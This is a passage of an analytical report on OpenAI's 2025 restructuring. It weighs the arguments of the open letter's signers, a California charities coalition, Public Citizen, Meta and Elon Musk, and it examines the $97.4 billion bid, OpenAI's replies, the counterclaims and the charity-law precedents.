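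OpenAI also argued that American companies had to reach AGI before Chinese ones. The signers answered that OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another American company or to the government, much as its Charter envisaged. This reply is less convincing, because a lab that hands over its resources loses most of its influence over what happens next unless the recipient agrees to conditions. Chan Loui reported that some AI experts thought OpenAI could pursue AGI more slowly and thoughtfully. That would make OpenAI safer, but it wouldn't slow down other developers.

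The critics had a stronger argument when they asked why raising money required the nonprofit to give up control. In its filing, OpenAI complained mostly about the caps, which investors found unfamiliar, and didn't explain how the caps were related to nonprofit control. Many successful companies also have nonprofit owners. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) discusses Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex, where foundations hold controlling stakes. These companies show that nonprofit control can last, but because they are established and profitable, they don't show that it suits a company that needs tens of billions of dollars from new investors. OpenAI's own lawyers mentioned Mozilla, the nonprofit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, to show that the arrangement was normal.

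The October 2025 agreement partly answered this question, because the nonprofit kept a weaker form of control. In a November 2025 update, Not for Private Gain described this as a change from management-level control to control over safety and security decisions, plus powers over who sits on the board. Nobody knows whether OpenAI could have raised the same money by removing the profit caps but keeping the old form of control.

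### Had control already failed?

The consumer group Public Citizen, another critic of OpenAI, had a different objection. It wrote to both attorneys general that since at least November 2023 the nonprofit had been "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business. It therefore wanted to dissolve the nonprofit and use the value of its assets for charity. If the nonprofit's control was only formal by then, it would lose nothing by selling that control, and only the price would matter.

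Events that month give this view some support. Alliance for Justice, an association of advocacy groups, observed that when the board removed Altman, it didn't foresee how much power employees would have once they threatened to leave for Microsoft. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) also suggested that the governance structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety.

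Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA went further in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract LexBlog published. Goldblatt compared how OpenAI and Anthropic responded in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense made demands of AI developers. OpenAI had the more elaborate governance structure but did not visibly resist. Anthropic had a less elaborate one and resisted at great commercial risk. Goldblatt attributed the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader. One confrontation can't rule out other explanations, but it is a good reason not to expect too much from a governance structure.

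The signers had anticipated the objection. In a note to their list of OpenAI's failings, they accepted that someone might read it as proof that the existing structure didn't work. They answered that a charity's duty gives officials something to enforce, and that officials should enforce it rather than let OpenAI remove it. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Ellen Aprill, Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz also urged government authorities to stay alert, warning that the business could put its profits ahead of the nonprofit's purpose. Even Goldblatt, who thinks that structure can't prevent failure, argues that it can make failure visible and give it consequences.

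There is also some evidence from after 2023 that oversight can change what the company does. Zico Kolter, a member of the nonprofit's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that its Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said that the committee's requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. Not for Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, though its organisers did not know when or why the committee had acted and saw warning signs elsewhere. The delays do not show that the board could dismiss a chief executive and have the decision hold, but they are some evidence that the nonprofit's control was worth something.

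### A board's freedom to choose

OpenAI might have argued more modestly that directors may choose how to pursue a charity's purpose. Frazier thought a mission as broad as OpenAI's could presumably allow many activities and structures. The economist Luigi Zingales, who signed the letter, raised a similar objection on the *Capitalisn't* podcast episode "Profit or Purpose?", asking Chan Loui why it should matter if a PBC took over with the same purpose.

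The answer to Zingales's question depends on the safeguards. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can copy the charity's purpose word for word, but its directors, unlike the charity's, may trade that purpose off against profit.

It is less clear whether the nonprofit itself would have kept its purpose. If its purpose changed, OpenAI would have needed a court's permission. According to Chan Loui and Horwitz's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), a court must first find that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must then be as near to the old one as possible. They thought OpenAI could at most argue that its purpose had become impracticable, and they doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit rules would persuade a judge. They also considered grants for health care and education too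 far from the original purpose.

Chan Loui expected OpenAI to reply that it was changing only the nonprofit's activities. She accepted that a charity with a general purpose could plausibly say this, but argued that OpenAI's purpose was tied very specifically to control of the business. The certificate provides limited support for this argument, because the purpose clause she quotes doesn't mention a subsidiary, even though OpenAI adopted that wording in 2020, a year after creating one. Her case is stronger if it rests on what the nonprofit did, since overseeing the company had become its main activity and California's courts can consider a charity's main activity.

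In Delaware, much would have depended on who approved the deal. Under *Oberly*, directors with a personal interest have to prove that a transaction is entirely fair, but if independent directors approve it, the attorney general has to prove that it's invalid. The signers' questions about which directors expected shares therefore bore on who would have the burden of proof. A board with no conflicts, good advice and a plan to spend the proceeds on AI safety would have been hard to beat in court.

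### What money could replace

Charities have sold their most important assets before. The Kirby foundation exchanged most of what it owned in one transaction, and nonprofit health providers became companies in the 1990s. Chan Loui and Horwitz, who opposed the December 2024 plan, thought OpenAI's nonprofit could also give up its position as parent if the deal met three conditions. The nonprofit would have to receive full market value, including payment for the loss of control. Most of its directors would need to have no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work would have to include monitoring AI companies and reporting on them. The signers of the open letter rejected any exchange of control for payment.

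The signers' best example of an asset that money couldn't replace was the controlling interest in Hershey Foods held by the trust behind the Milton Hershey School. In 2002 the trust wanted to sell that interest, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop it. The signers cited the court's finding that even a premium for control would be inadequate, because of the "symbiotic relationship" between the trust and the company. This case is closer to OpenAI's situation than either *Oberly* or *Holt*, since it concerned the sale of control itself. But a Pennsylvania ruling doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California.

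*Oberly* may also help here in a way the signers didn't mention. The court judged the fairness of the price by what the shares were worth to the foundation, not to the buyer. That value is a sum of money for a foundation that only invests and gives money away, but for OpenAI's nonprofit it would also include a say over how the company develops AGI. The nonprofit could value that say only by asking what else would give it a similar one.

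The nonprofit could have tried to buy another AI company. OpenAI's lawyers noted in May 2025 that xAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $120 billion, and that October the nonprofit's shares in OpenAI were worth slightly more, about $130 billion. But to buy xAI, the nonprofit would have had to find buyers for those shares and persuade Musk to sell. There are few leading developers and their owners want to keep them, which is the best support for the signers' claim that the nonprofit could no longer buy equal influence.

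The monitoring that Chan Loui and Horwitz proposed is a more realistic alternative. A well-funded, independent monitor could examine every AI company, whereas the charity's control covers only OpenAI. However, the monitor could only publish its findings and rely on others to act on them, while a board in control can stop a release. The monitor is a poor substitute if the greatest danger will come from a few decisions inside whichever company reaches AGI first. It is a better one if several companies get there at about the same time, because controlling one of them would then have much less effect on the outcome.

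Neither state's attorney general had to choose between these views. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, Jennings looked for the nonprofit to keep control and, separately, to be treated fairly in the deal. Fortune (2026) pointed out that under the agreement that followed, the nonprofit could sell all its shares and still control the company's board. No court has ruled on whether the nonprofit could have sold that control instead.

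## Why did California charities and unions want OpenAI's assets moved to independent hands?

A coalition of California charities, foundations and unions thought OpenAI's nonprofit had already lost control of the business in practice when it tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023. The coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to find out what the nonprofit's assets were worth and move them to charities with no connection to OpenAI. The open letter's signers instead wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business.

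### Who the petitioners were

Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity led the coalition. The San Francisco Foundation is a large community foundation that makes grants in the Bay Area, and LatinoProsperity campaigns to close the Latino wealth gap. On 29 January 2025, they and the leaders of 25 other organisations wrote to Bonta, asking him to go to court to stop the restructuring and telling him that a formal complaint would follow (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

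The coalition filed its complaint, the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, on 9 April. It had about 60 members by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), which described the petition as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. Most of the signatories were foundations or community groups working on issues such as housing, racial equality and criminal justice. The labour signatories were the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the Western States Council of the United Food and Commercial Workers, and United Domestic Workers, a union of home carers. The petition's case is about charity law, and it mentions job losses only in a list of harms that AI might cause.

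In August 2025 Encode AI introduced the coalition as the "newly-named EyesOnOpenAI Coalition", with more than 60 member organisations and Aguilar as co-chair.

### What they accused OpenAI of

By 2019 the nonprofit employed leading researchers and had valuable software, and it had received almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018 alone. The petitioners argued that California law required all of these assets to be used for the charity's purpose. That year OpenAI moved its staff, research and most of its operations into the new for-profit company. The petitioners conceded that the new structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the company, but they argued that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general.

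They also objected to the investors' terms. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. According to press reports, later deals gave Microsoft 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. While Microsoft received 49%, the nonprofit would get 2%.

The petitioners thought the profit caps were so high that they might be "entirely theoretical". The open letter's signers wanted to keep the caps, but they were thinking of a company that succeeds in building AGI.

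Altman's return was the petitioners' main evidence that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust, because they thought a board unable to dismiss him could not protect the charity's assets. They also objected that OpenAI had changed its purpose in 2020 by dropping a commitment to open-source its technology for anyone to use. They compared this to *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeal court ruled that a charity that had long run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead.

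The complaint about open-sourcing is fairly weak. The original certificate said only that OpenAI would "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable", which left the board a lot of discretion, and the petitioners acknowledged serious arguments against open-sourcing AI. They relied mostly on timing, which is suspicious but doesn't prove a motive. The change came soon after Microsoft invested, and Microsoft gained the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's technology as a service.

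The petitioners also claimed that OpenAI was violating its federal tax exemption. An exempt charity must operate for charitable purposes, and its earnings must not go to private parties. They argued that investors had become the real beneficiaries of OpenAI's work, and cited *Est of Hawaii* (1979), in which the US Tax Court found that a nonprofit was "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations" it dealt with. They feared that other start-ups would copy OpenAI by collecting tax-deductible donations in their risky early years and converting to for-profit companies once profits seemed likely.

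The petitioners alleged conflicts of interest involving both Microsoft and Altman. Their most specific allegation was about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023. Altman legally owned the fund and had not told the board. He gave up control in March 2024. One explanation for his ownership was that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to set it up. The petitioners replied that a fund set up in a hurry needed more supervision from the board, which is a fair point. They were less careful when they wrote that the board had learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, an early language model. The headline of the article they cited is about the launch of ChatGPT.

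Most of these claims depend on whether the nonprofit really controlled the business. If it did, the 2019 transfer was lawful by the petitioners' own account, and investors could make money without the charity betraying its purpose. The events of November 2023 therefore mattered much more to their case than the wording about open source.

### What they wanted Bonta to do

The petitioners asked for an investigation with forensic accounting, followed by a lawsuit. The lawsuit would seek a court order to stop the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with the concerns about its charitable assets. It would also seek a full valuation of those assets, including the nonprofit's right to control the business, and their distribution to new or existing charities that were fully independent of OpenAI and able to advance its original purpose.

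They wanted the nonprofit's assets valued at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount that Musk and other investors had offered for them in February 2025. Their publicity gave a much higher figure, with the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* referring to "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets. But $300 billion was the value of the whole business, and investors and employees had claims on much of it.

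Public Citizen wanted to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit, and its *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General* (Weissman, 2024) had already suggested moving the assets to one or more foundations.

The petitioners' legal argument also ruled out spending the money on housing or health care. The petition accordingly required recipients to advance OpenAI's purposes, but the coalition's public statements were often about "the public good" in general. A recipient would have needed expertise in AI and the ability to manage tens of billions of dollars, and few charities have both.

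### The health-care conversions of the 1990s

The coalition modeled its proposal on deals from the 1980s and 1990s in which nonprofit hospitals and health insurers across the United States became for-profit companies. State officials allowed many of these conversions on the condition that the value of the charity's assets went into new foundations. According to the coalition's January letter, the deals created more than 60 foundations with about $10 billion in initial assets.

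Two of the conversions took place in California:

- Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in January 1993. Under pressure from the attorney general and the state's health-plan regulator, it agreed to fund two foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with cash and stock worth over $3 billion.
- Health Net, another large insurer, created The California Wellness Foundation when it became a for-profit company. The foundation received $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's stock, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025).

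The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation both signed the petition. Richard Tate, who runs the Wellness Foundation, said it existed because earlier attorneys general had acted. Both foundations knew from experience that moving assets to independent hands could work, though that experience also inclined them to favor it.

The precedent shows that officials can make a charity's managers pay for what they take into private business, and that the resulting foundations can last for decades. It is less helpful for judging whether money can replace control. When an insurer becomes a for-profit company, its customers can still buy insurance elsewhere, and a health foundation can use the proceeds to pay for care. The open letter's signers had said that grants could not replace control of an AI developer.

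The Health Net deal also shows that a foundation can be independent of a company's managers but still depend on the company's share price. A new charity holding OpenAI stock would have a financial interest in the company's success until it sold the stock.

### Independence and control

Blackwell told reporters that the coalition was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. He wanted OpenAI to account properly for the assets, and he wanted an independent organisation to emerge. When the open letter came out two weeks after the petition, Fortune contrasted the coalition's focus on fair market value with the signers' more basic objection to the conversion.

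The two aims can conflict. An independent charity couldn't stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, but a nonprofit that controlled the company could. However, that nonprofit's directors would also be responsible for the business, and every successful release would make the nonprofit richer. The coalition worried most that the directors wouldn't use their power against the business, while the open letter's signers worried most that they would lose it.

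The petitioners warned that taking away the nonprofit's control would cause "irreparable harm", yet they also wanted a valuer to put a price on that control. These positions are consistent if payment was a second-best remedy for a board that had already failed, but they conflict if no payment could make up for losing control, as the open letter's signers believed.

In principle, a separate charity with none of OpenAI's existing directors could have satisfied both groups by taking over the nonprofit's right to choose the company's board. But investors had supported Altman against the old board, and they might have refused to fund a company controlled by a more independent board.

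### OpenAI's thirteen-page reply

OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, replied to the petition in a letter to Bonta dated 15 May 2025. Much of the letter relies on OpenAI's announcement ten days earlier that the nonprofit would keep control.

The lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was considering a conversion, or that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Obsolete pointed out that the petitioners had correctly described OpenAI's plan as it stood in April. The lawyers had a stronger case against the word "conversion", because even under the December 2024 plan the nonprofit would have remained a charity while its subsidiary changed form. But the petitioners' main objection was to the loss of control, and OpenAI answered that objection by changing its plan.

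The lawyers also cited the new plan in rejecting the petitioners' remedies. They saw no reason to stop a restructuring that OpenAI no longer intended, or to value the assets as if control were changing hands. They called Musk's bid a sham, a criticism that also applies to the original petition's use of his number. A rival's offer is poor evidence of value if its purpose is to obstruct, and Musk's lawyers had said he would drop the bid if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan. The petitioners could have asked for an independent valuation without citing his bid.

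The letter's best answer was to the claim that assets had been diverted. According to the lawyers, the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial stakes in the for-profit company. It had exchanged its earlier assets for a capped stake in 2019, and an independent valuation commissioned by the board had found the exchange fair. On this account, like a charity that sells a building at a fair price, the nonprofit had lost nothing.

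The lawyers' answer addresses the April petition, and if the valuation was sound, it largely refutes the claim that the 2019 transfer gave assets away. But the lawyers stated neither the value nor the size of the stake, so the petitioners' request for a full accounting was still reasonable. They also didn't address control, which the petitioners counted as a separate asset. On whether OpenAI had reported the 2019 change to the attorney general, the lawyers cited a registration report from November 2020, about 20 months after OpenAI announced the change.

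The lawyers argued that the 1990s health-care cases relied on statutes that apply only to nonprofits that run or control health facilities. They were right that those statutes don't cover OpenAI. But California passed them in 1996, partly in response to deals like these, so they can't have given officials power over Blue Cross's transfer in 1993. The petition itself relied on general charity law. A better objection, which the lawyers didn't make, is that a health-plan regulator had helped put pressure on Blue Cross, and Bonta had no comparable partner.

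The lawyers answered the tax claim with their comparison to Mozilla, whose subsidiary has done business with Google and Yahoo. The example shows that a charity can lawfully own a commercial business, but not that OpenAI's terms were acceptable, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary, while OpenAI's investors had claims on most of its expected profits. The lawyers had a stronger point about who should decide tax questions. When Bonta's office refused Musk relator status in April, it had said that such questions were for the federal Internal Revenue Service. The petitioners had cited federal cases mainly as a guide for state officials, but after that refusal Bonta was unlikely to sue mainly over tax.

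The lawyers also wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". The positions did overlap somewhat, since the coalition had called the arguments in Musk's lawsuit persuasive and used his bid as a minimum price. But the lawyers offered no evidence that the coalition was acting for a competitor, and a legal argument isn't wrong just because a competitor also makes it. Aguilar complained to Obsolete that OpenAI was implying his members worked with Musk while also emailing them individually to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals".

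On conflicts of interest, the lawyers replied that Microsoft had no seat on the board and had negotiated its deals at arm's length, and that OpenAI had tightened its rules since 2023. They did not mention Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund or the decision to drop the open-source commitment. They also did not discuss *Holt* or *Queen of Angels*, the petitioners' most relevant California cases. They argued that three others differed from OpenAI's case. One of those was about fraudulent telemarketing and had little in common with OpenAI's situation.

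### The nonprofit commission and the $50 million fund

OpenAI was also trying to win over the kinds of organisations that had signed the petition. In April 2025 it announced a commission to advise its nonprofit, and it named the members on 15 April, six days after the petition. They included Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment. Daniel Zingale, a former senior executive at the same foundation, convened the group.

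The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) tied the appointments to OpenAI's need for support for its plan. OpenAI presented the commission as proof that the nonprofit was not going away. "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work", a spokesman told KQED on the day of the petition. OpenAI had announced the commission before the petition, so it can't have been a response to it, but Bonta's inquiry and the coalition's first letter came before the announcement.

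The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit published *The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission Report* in July 2025. Its members consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months. They wrote that they had arranged every meeting themselves and that OpenAI had given them full access to its senior researchers. They quoted several petitioners, including the San Francisco Foundation and PICO California, a network of faith groups. They also admitted that some communities were sceptical of the process.

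Many of their recommendations were about philanthropy, such as paying for AI education, local organising and independent safety research. They also wanted a substantial emergency fund for community groups that had lost other support. They agreed with the coalition on several points of governance, calling for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets, strong rules on conflicts of interest and protection from interference by the for-profit business. They described supervision by the attorneys general as a strength.

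But the commission wanted the existing nonprofit to remain in charge and receive guaranteed funding from the business, and did not propose moving the assets elsewhere. The coalition saw such funding as the problem, because a charity that relies on a company for its income has a reason to avoid restraining it.

Newsday reported that OpenAI did not have to follow any of the commission's advice. OpenAI's board thanked the commission for "valuable input" and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any particular recommendation. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations. Its lawyers had mentioned a separate $50 million in May, which was for research grants, computing and software access for universities and other research institutions.

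The fund gave community groups useful money, and OpenAI could present it as an early example of what a richer nonprofit would do. But it did not address the governance changes that the commission and the coalition had asked for. It was also small, at about 0.05% of the $100 billion stake that OpenAI would soon promise the nonprofit. Charities hoping for a grant might also hesitate to criticise OpenAI. The commission had heard a similar complaint about philanthropy in general, and advised the nonprofit not to make grantees copy a funder's language to win support.

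The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* later reported a $40.5 million round of grants. Aguilar still doubted the foundation's independence and asked whether it was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

### The coalition's demands after May 2025

Not for Private Gain's organisers had cautiously welcomed OpenAI's May plan, but the coalition was much less satisfied. Blackwell said the plan failed to address "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit" and called for an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* collected his statements.

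The coalition met Bonta in May and wrote to him again in June. Its proposal was more detailed by then, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. A separate nonprofit would receive the charitable assets unrelated to OpenAI's commercial operations. Its board would be chosen through a transparent process and have the authority to monitor the company and enforce oversight. This would have partly combined independence with control, but the plan required the new nonprofit to have legal rights over the company, such as a veto or the power to appoint directors. OpenAI or a court would have had to grant those rights.

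In August the coalition joined Not for Private Gain's organisers and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in an open letter asking OpenAI to explain its plans. The groups wanted different remedies, but they could work together on the letter because none of them could judge the restructuring without knowing its terms.

OpenAI's chairman announced on 11 September that the nonprofit would have control and a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). The stake exceeded the petition's $97.4 billion minimum, but *Why advocates say OpenAI’s $100B nonprofit plan is a bad deal* (San Francisco Examiner, 2025) reported that advocates and leading philanthropic organisations urged both attorneys general later that month to reject the plan. The coalition had never been concerned only with the amount. It also doubted the independence of the nonprofit, which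 would still own the shares.

The October 2025 agreement left the assets with that nonprofit. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the San Francisco Foundation, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, stayed in the campaign, and the coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal.

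## Why did Meta and Musk oppose the plan, and do their motives matter?

OpenAI's lawyers complained that the California coalition sounded like OpenAI's competitors. Meta and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, do compete with OpenAI, and both had tried to stop the restructuring. They said they were defending charitable assets, but they also stood to gain if OpenAI found it harder to raise money. That interest is a good reason to distrust the prices and remedies they proposed. It doesn't make their legal arguments wrong, and the charities and former staff made some of the same ones.

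Microsoft was on OpenAI's side, as an investor and as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. The positions of other AI developers, such as Google and Anthropic, are less clear.

### Meta's letter to Bonta

On 12 December 2024, two weeks before OpenAI published its plan, Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to block the restructuring and look into OpenAI's past conduct as a nonprofit. Jaiswal's *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* reports Meta's argument that, if OpenAI's approach was lawful, people who put money into a nonprofit could make the same profits as ordinary investors and also get tax write-offs. Meta also warned of imitators that would be "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable", as quoted in Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too*.

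The complaint about tax write-offs doesn't fit OpenAI very well. Donors could deduct their gifts but didn't receive shares in return. Investors in the 2019 subsidiary bought a capped share of its profits, which didn't qualify for a charitable deduction. Musk came closest to being both donor and investor, but according to OpenAI's counterclaims in his lawsuit (OpenAI, 2025), he turned down an offer of equity in the subsidiary. Meta could still argue that investors profited from research funded by tax-deductible gifts, but those gifts totaled less than $140 million.

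The warning about imitators is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on who received the deduction. The California coalition made the same argument four months later. OpenAI could reply that its own experience would deter most founders from copying it, since investors disliked its structure and two attorneys general were examining its plans. But the attorneys general were a deterrent only if they were willing to object to such plans.

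Meta's letter also supported letting Musk and Shivon Zilis represent the public's interests in his lawsuit. Zilis, a former OpenAI director and an associate of Musk, had joined the suit as a plaintiff. This was the weakest part of the letter, because Bonta's office already represented the public and Musk owned a rival company. In April 2025 the office refused Musk permission to sue in the state's name.

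Blocking the restructuring would have preserved Meta's advantage over OpenAI in competing for researchers. As an ordinary company, Meta could offer them conventional shares, which OpenAI couldn't do without changing its structure. According to a court filing from August 2025, quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*, Meta was offering leading researchers $100 million or more and trying to poach OpenAI's staff.

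Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, answered that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value" for its stake. Two months later, Musk gave a figure for what that stake was worth.

### Musk's $97.4 billion offer

In January 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked both attorneys general to open bidding for OpenAI so that the market could set a value on its charitable assets. On 10 February he sent OpenAI's board an offer from a group led by Musk to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.4 billion, according to Toonkel and Jin (2025), in *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman’s plans to convert OpenAI*. The group included xAI, the investment firms Valor, Baron Capital, Atreides and Vy Capital, the venture firm 8VC, and a fund belonging to the Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel. xAI could have merged with OpenAI after a sale. Toberoff said the group would match or exceed any higher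 bid.

Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* that the four-page letter of intent included a promise to pay entirely in cash, a deadline of 10 May and a request for access to OpenAI's records, facilities and staff.

The $97.4 billion offer was awkward for OpenAI because the December 2024 plan required someone to decide how many shares the nonprofit should receive, and every share it received would leave less for investors and employees. The offer equaled 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued the whole company in October 2024, and about 32% of $300 billion, the highest valuation OpenAI was discussing for a new round. On either valuation, directors who accepted a much smaller stake for the nonprofit would have had to explain to two attorneys general why they had turned down more money. The nonprofit eventually kept control and received 26% of a company worth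 about $500 billion. Nobody has shown how much the bid influenced the size of that stake.

OpenAI had good reasons to doubt the price. According to the letter, the price was based partly on OpenAI's financial projections, but OpenAI replied that it had never given projections to any of the named bidders. Ron Baron, one of the investors, said on television that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the total, and suggested that the purpose was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. His remark is stronger evidence of that motive than the letter's request for access to OpenAI's records, which any serious buyer would make. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

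Within days, Musk's lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. OpenAI's counterclaims cite a report of this offer as a sign that the bid was never serious. The offer also fits Toberoff's position from the start that the charity must be paid if its leaders were taking away its control, which implies that it was owed nothing if it kept control. Either way, Musk seems to have cared more about stopping the restructuring than about owning the assets.

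The bid was also hard to reconcile with his lawsuit. As Semafor's *OpenAI board rejects Elon Musk's takeover bid* (2025) notes, he had sued to stop charitable assets from passing into private hands, and he now proposed to buy them with a for-profit company. Two months later, Not for Private Gain's signers argued that the nonprofit couldn't give up control at any price. That argument would have ruled out a sale to Musk as well.

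OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Taylor called it Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, wrote to Toberoff that it was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission", according to Spectrum News 13 (2025). Savitt's reason helped the independent critics, because if the board could refuse $97.4 billion for the sake of the mission, its own plan to give up control also had to serve the mission, whatever the price. OpenAI could answer that its public benefit corporation (PBC) would keep the mission while xAI would not. But the critics doubted that a PBC's directors would be bound to put that mission first.

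### Musk's message to Zuckerberg

A week before the bid, on 3 February 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, texted Musk to offer help with DOGE, the cost-cutting body Musk was running for President Trump. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg suggested discussing it "live", and Musk offered to call him the next day. Rogelberg reported the exchange in March 2026, after it appeared in newly unsealed court documents.

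OpenAI had disclosed the approach the previous August, when it asked the judge to make Meta hand over documents about the bid. Musk had acknowledged under oath talking to Zuckerberg about financing, according to CTV News. Meta objected to OpenAI's request, and Metz and Wagner quote it as saying it "did not participate". Neither Meta nor Zuckerberg signed the letter of intent.

The messages show that Musk wanted Meta as a partner, but they are poor evidence of a joint campaign. Meta had written to Bonta more than seven weeks earlier, and Musk's question reads like a first approach about a bid. Musk's lawyers objected that his exchanges with Zuckerberg were irrelevant to his claims and would only turn people against him. They had a point, since the texts have no bearing on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The texts are more relevant to whether the bid was genuine, and they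 help Musk somewhat on that question, because someone making a sham bid would have less reason to look for a partner with Meta's money.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 9 April 2025, the day the California coalition filed its petition, OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI. It described the bid as the latest step in a two-year campaign of harassment. Musk had quietly incorporated xAI in March 2023 and, days later, backed a six-month pause on AI models more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4. He had then demanded OpenAI's internal documents without revealing that he was building a competitor. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court in August.

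OpenAI claimed unfair competition, alleging that the bid was meant to make fundraising harder and that it deceived the public about Musk's intentions. It also claimed interference with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. OpenAI asked for damages and a court order to stop further interference.

OpenAI gave fairly little evidence that the bid had harmed it. It had paid advisers and used staff time to assess the offer. More seriously, it alleged that the bid had already made its relationships with investors "more costly and burdensome" and might raise its cost of capital, but it gave no figures and named no investor who had pulled out. By then it had also agreed to the $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank.

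OpenAI had better evidence about Musk's past. It alleged that in 2017 he demanded to be chief executive of a new for-profit company, with a majority of its shares and control of its board. He had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned him by email that such a structure could lead to an "AGI dictatorship". Musk later proposed absorbing OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. If this account is right, he was willing to see a for-profit company develop AGI as long as he ran it.

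On 12 August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (Sophia, 2025, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*). She found that they stated a valid legal case, which OpenAI still had to prove. Musk's $97 billion bid also came up at the trial of his own claims. According to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, his lawyers opened the door to damaging evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document.

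Musk lost that trial in May 2026 because he had sued too late, but the counterclaims continued. In August he filed a detailed answer, which MLex summarised in *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). His defences included "unclean hands", the argument that a court shouldn't help a party that has itself behaved wrongly in the matter.

### Judging an argument apart from its author

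Bonta had to decide whether OpenAI could use assets built by a charity for private gain. The answer depends on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, on cases such as *Holt* and on what happened to the assets, and it would be the same if someone other than Meta had sent the letter.

The same rule applies to OpenAI, whose investors and employees had at least as much to gain from the restructuring as Meta had to lose. It would be just as wrong to dismiss OpenAI's argument about the cost of computing power because the company wanted the money.

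Motives matter more when others can't check a party's claims. Bonta's lawyers could check a legal argument by reading the cases, but outsiders needed OpenAI's accounts to check a price. The coalition was independent, but it took a risk by adopting a competitor's figure, Musk's $97.4 billion, as a minimum. An interested party may also leave things out. Musk presented himself as a donor whom OpenAI had deceived, while OpenAI published the emails about his own plans for a for-profit company. Each side had a reason to publish what the other had omitted, so the public learned more from both than it would have from either alone.

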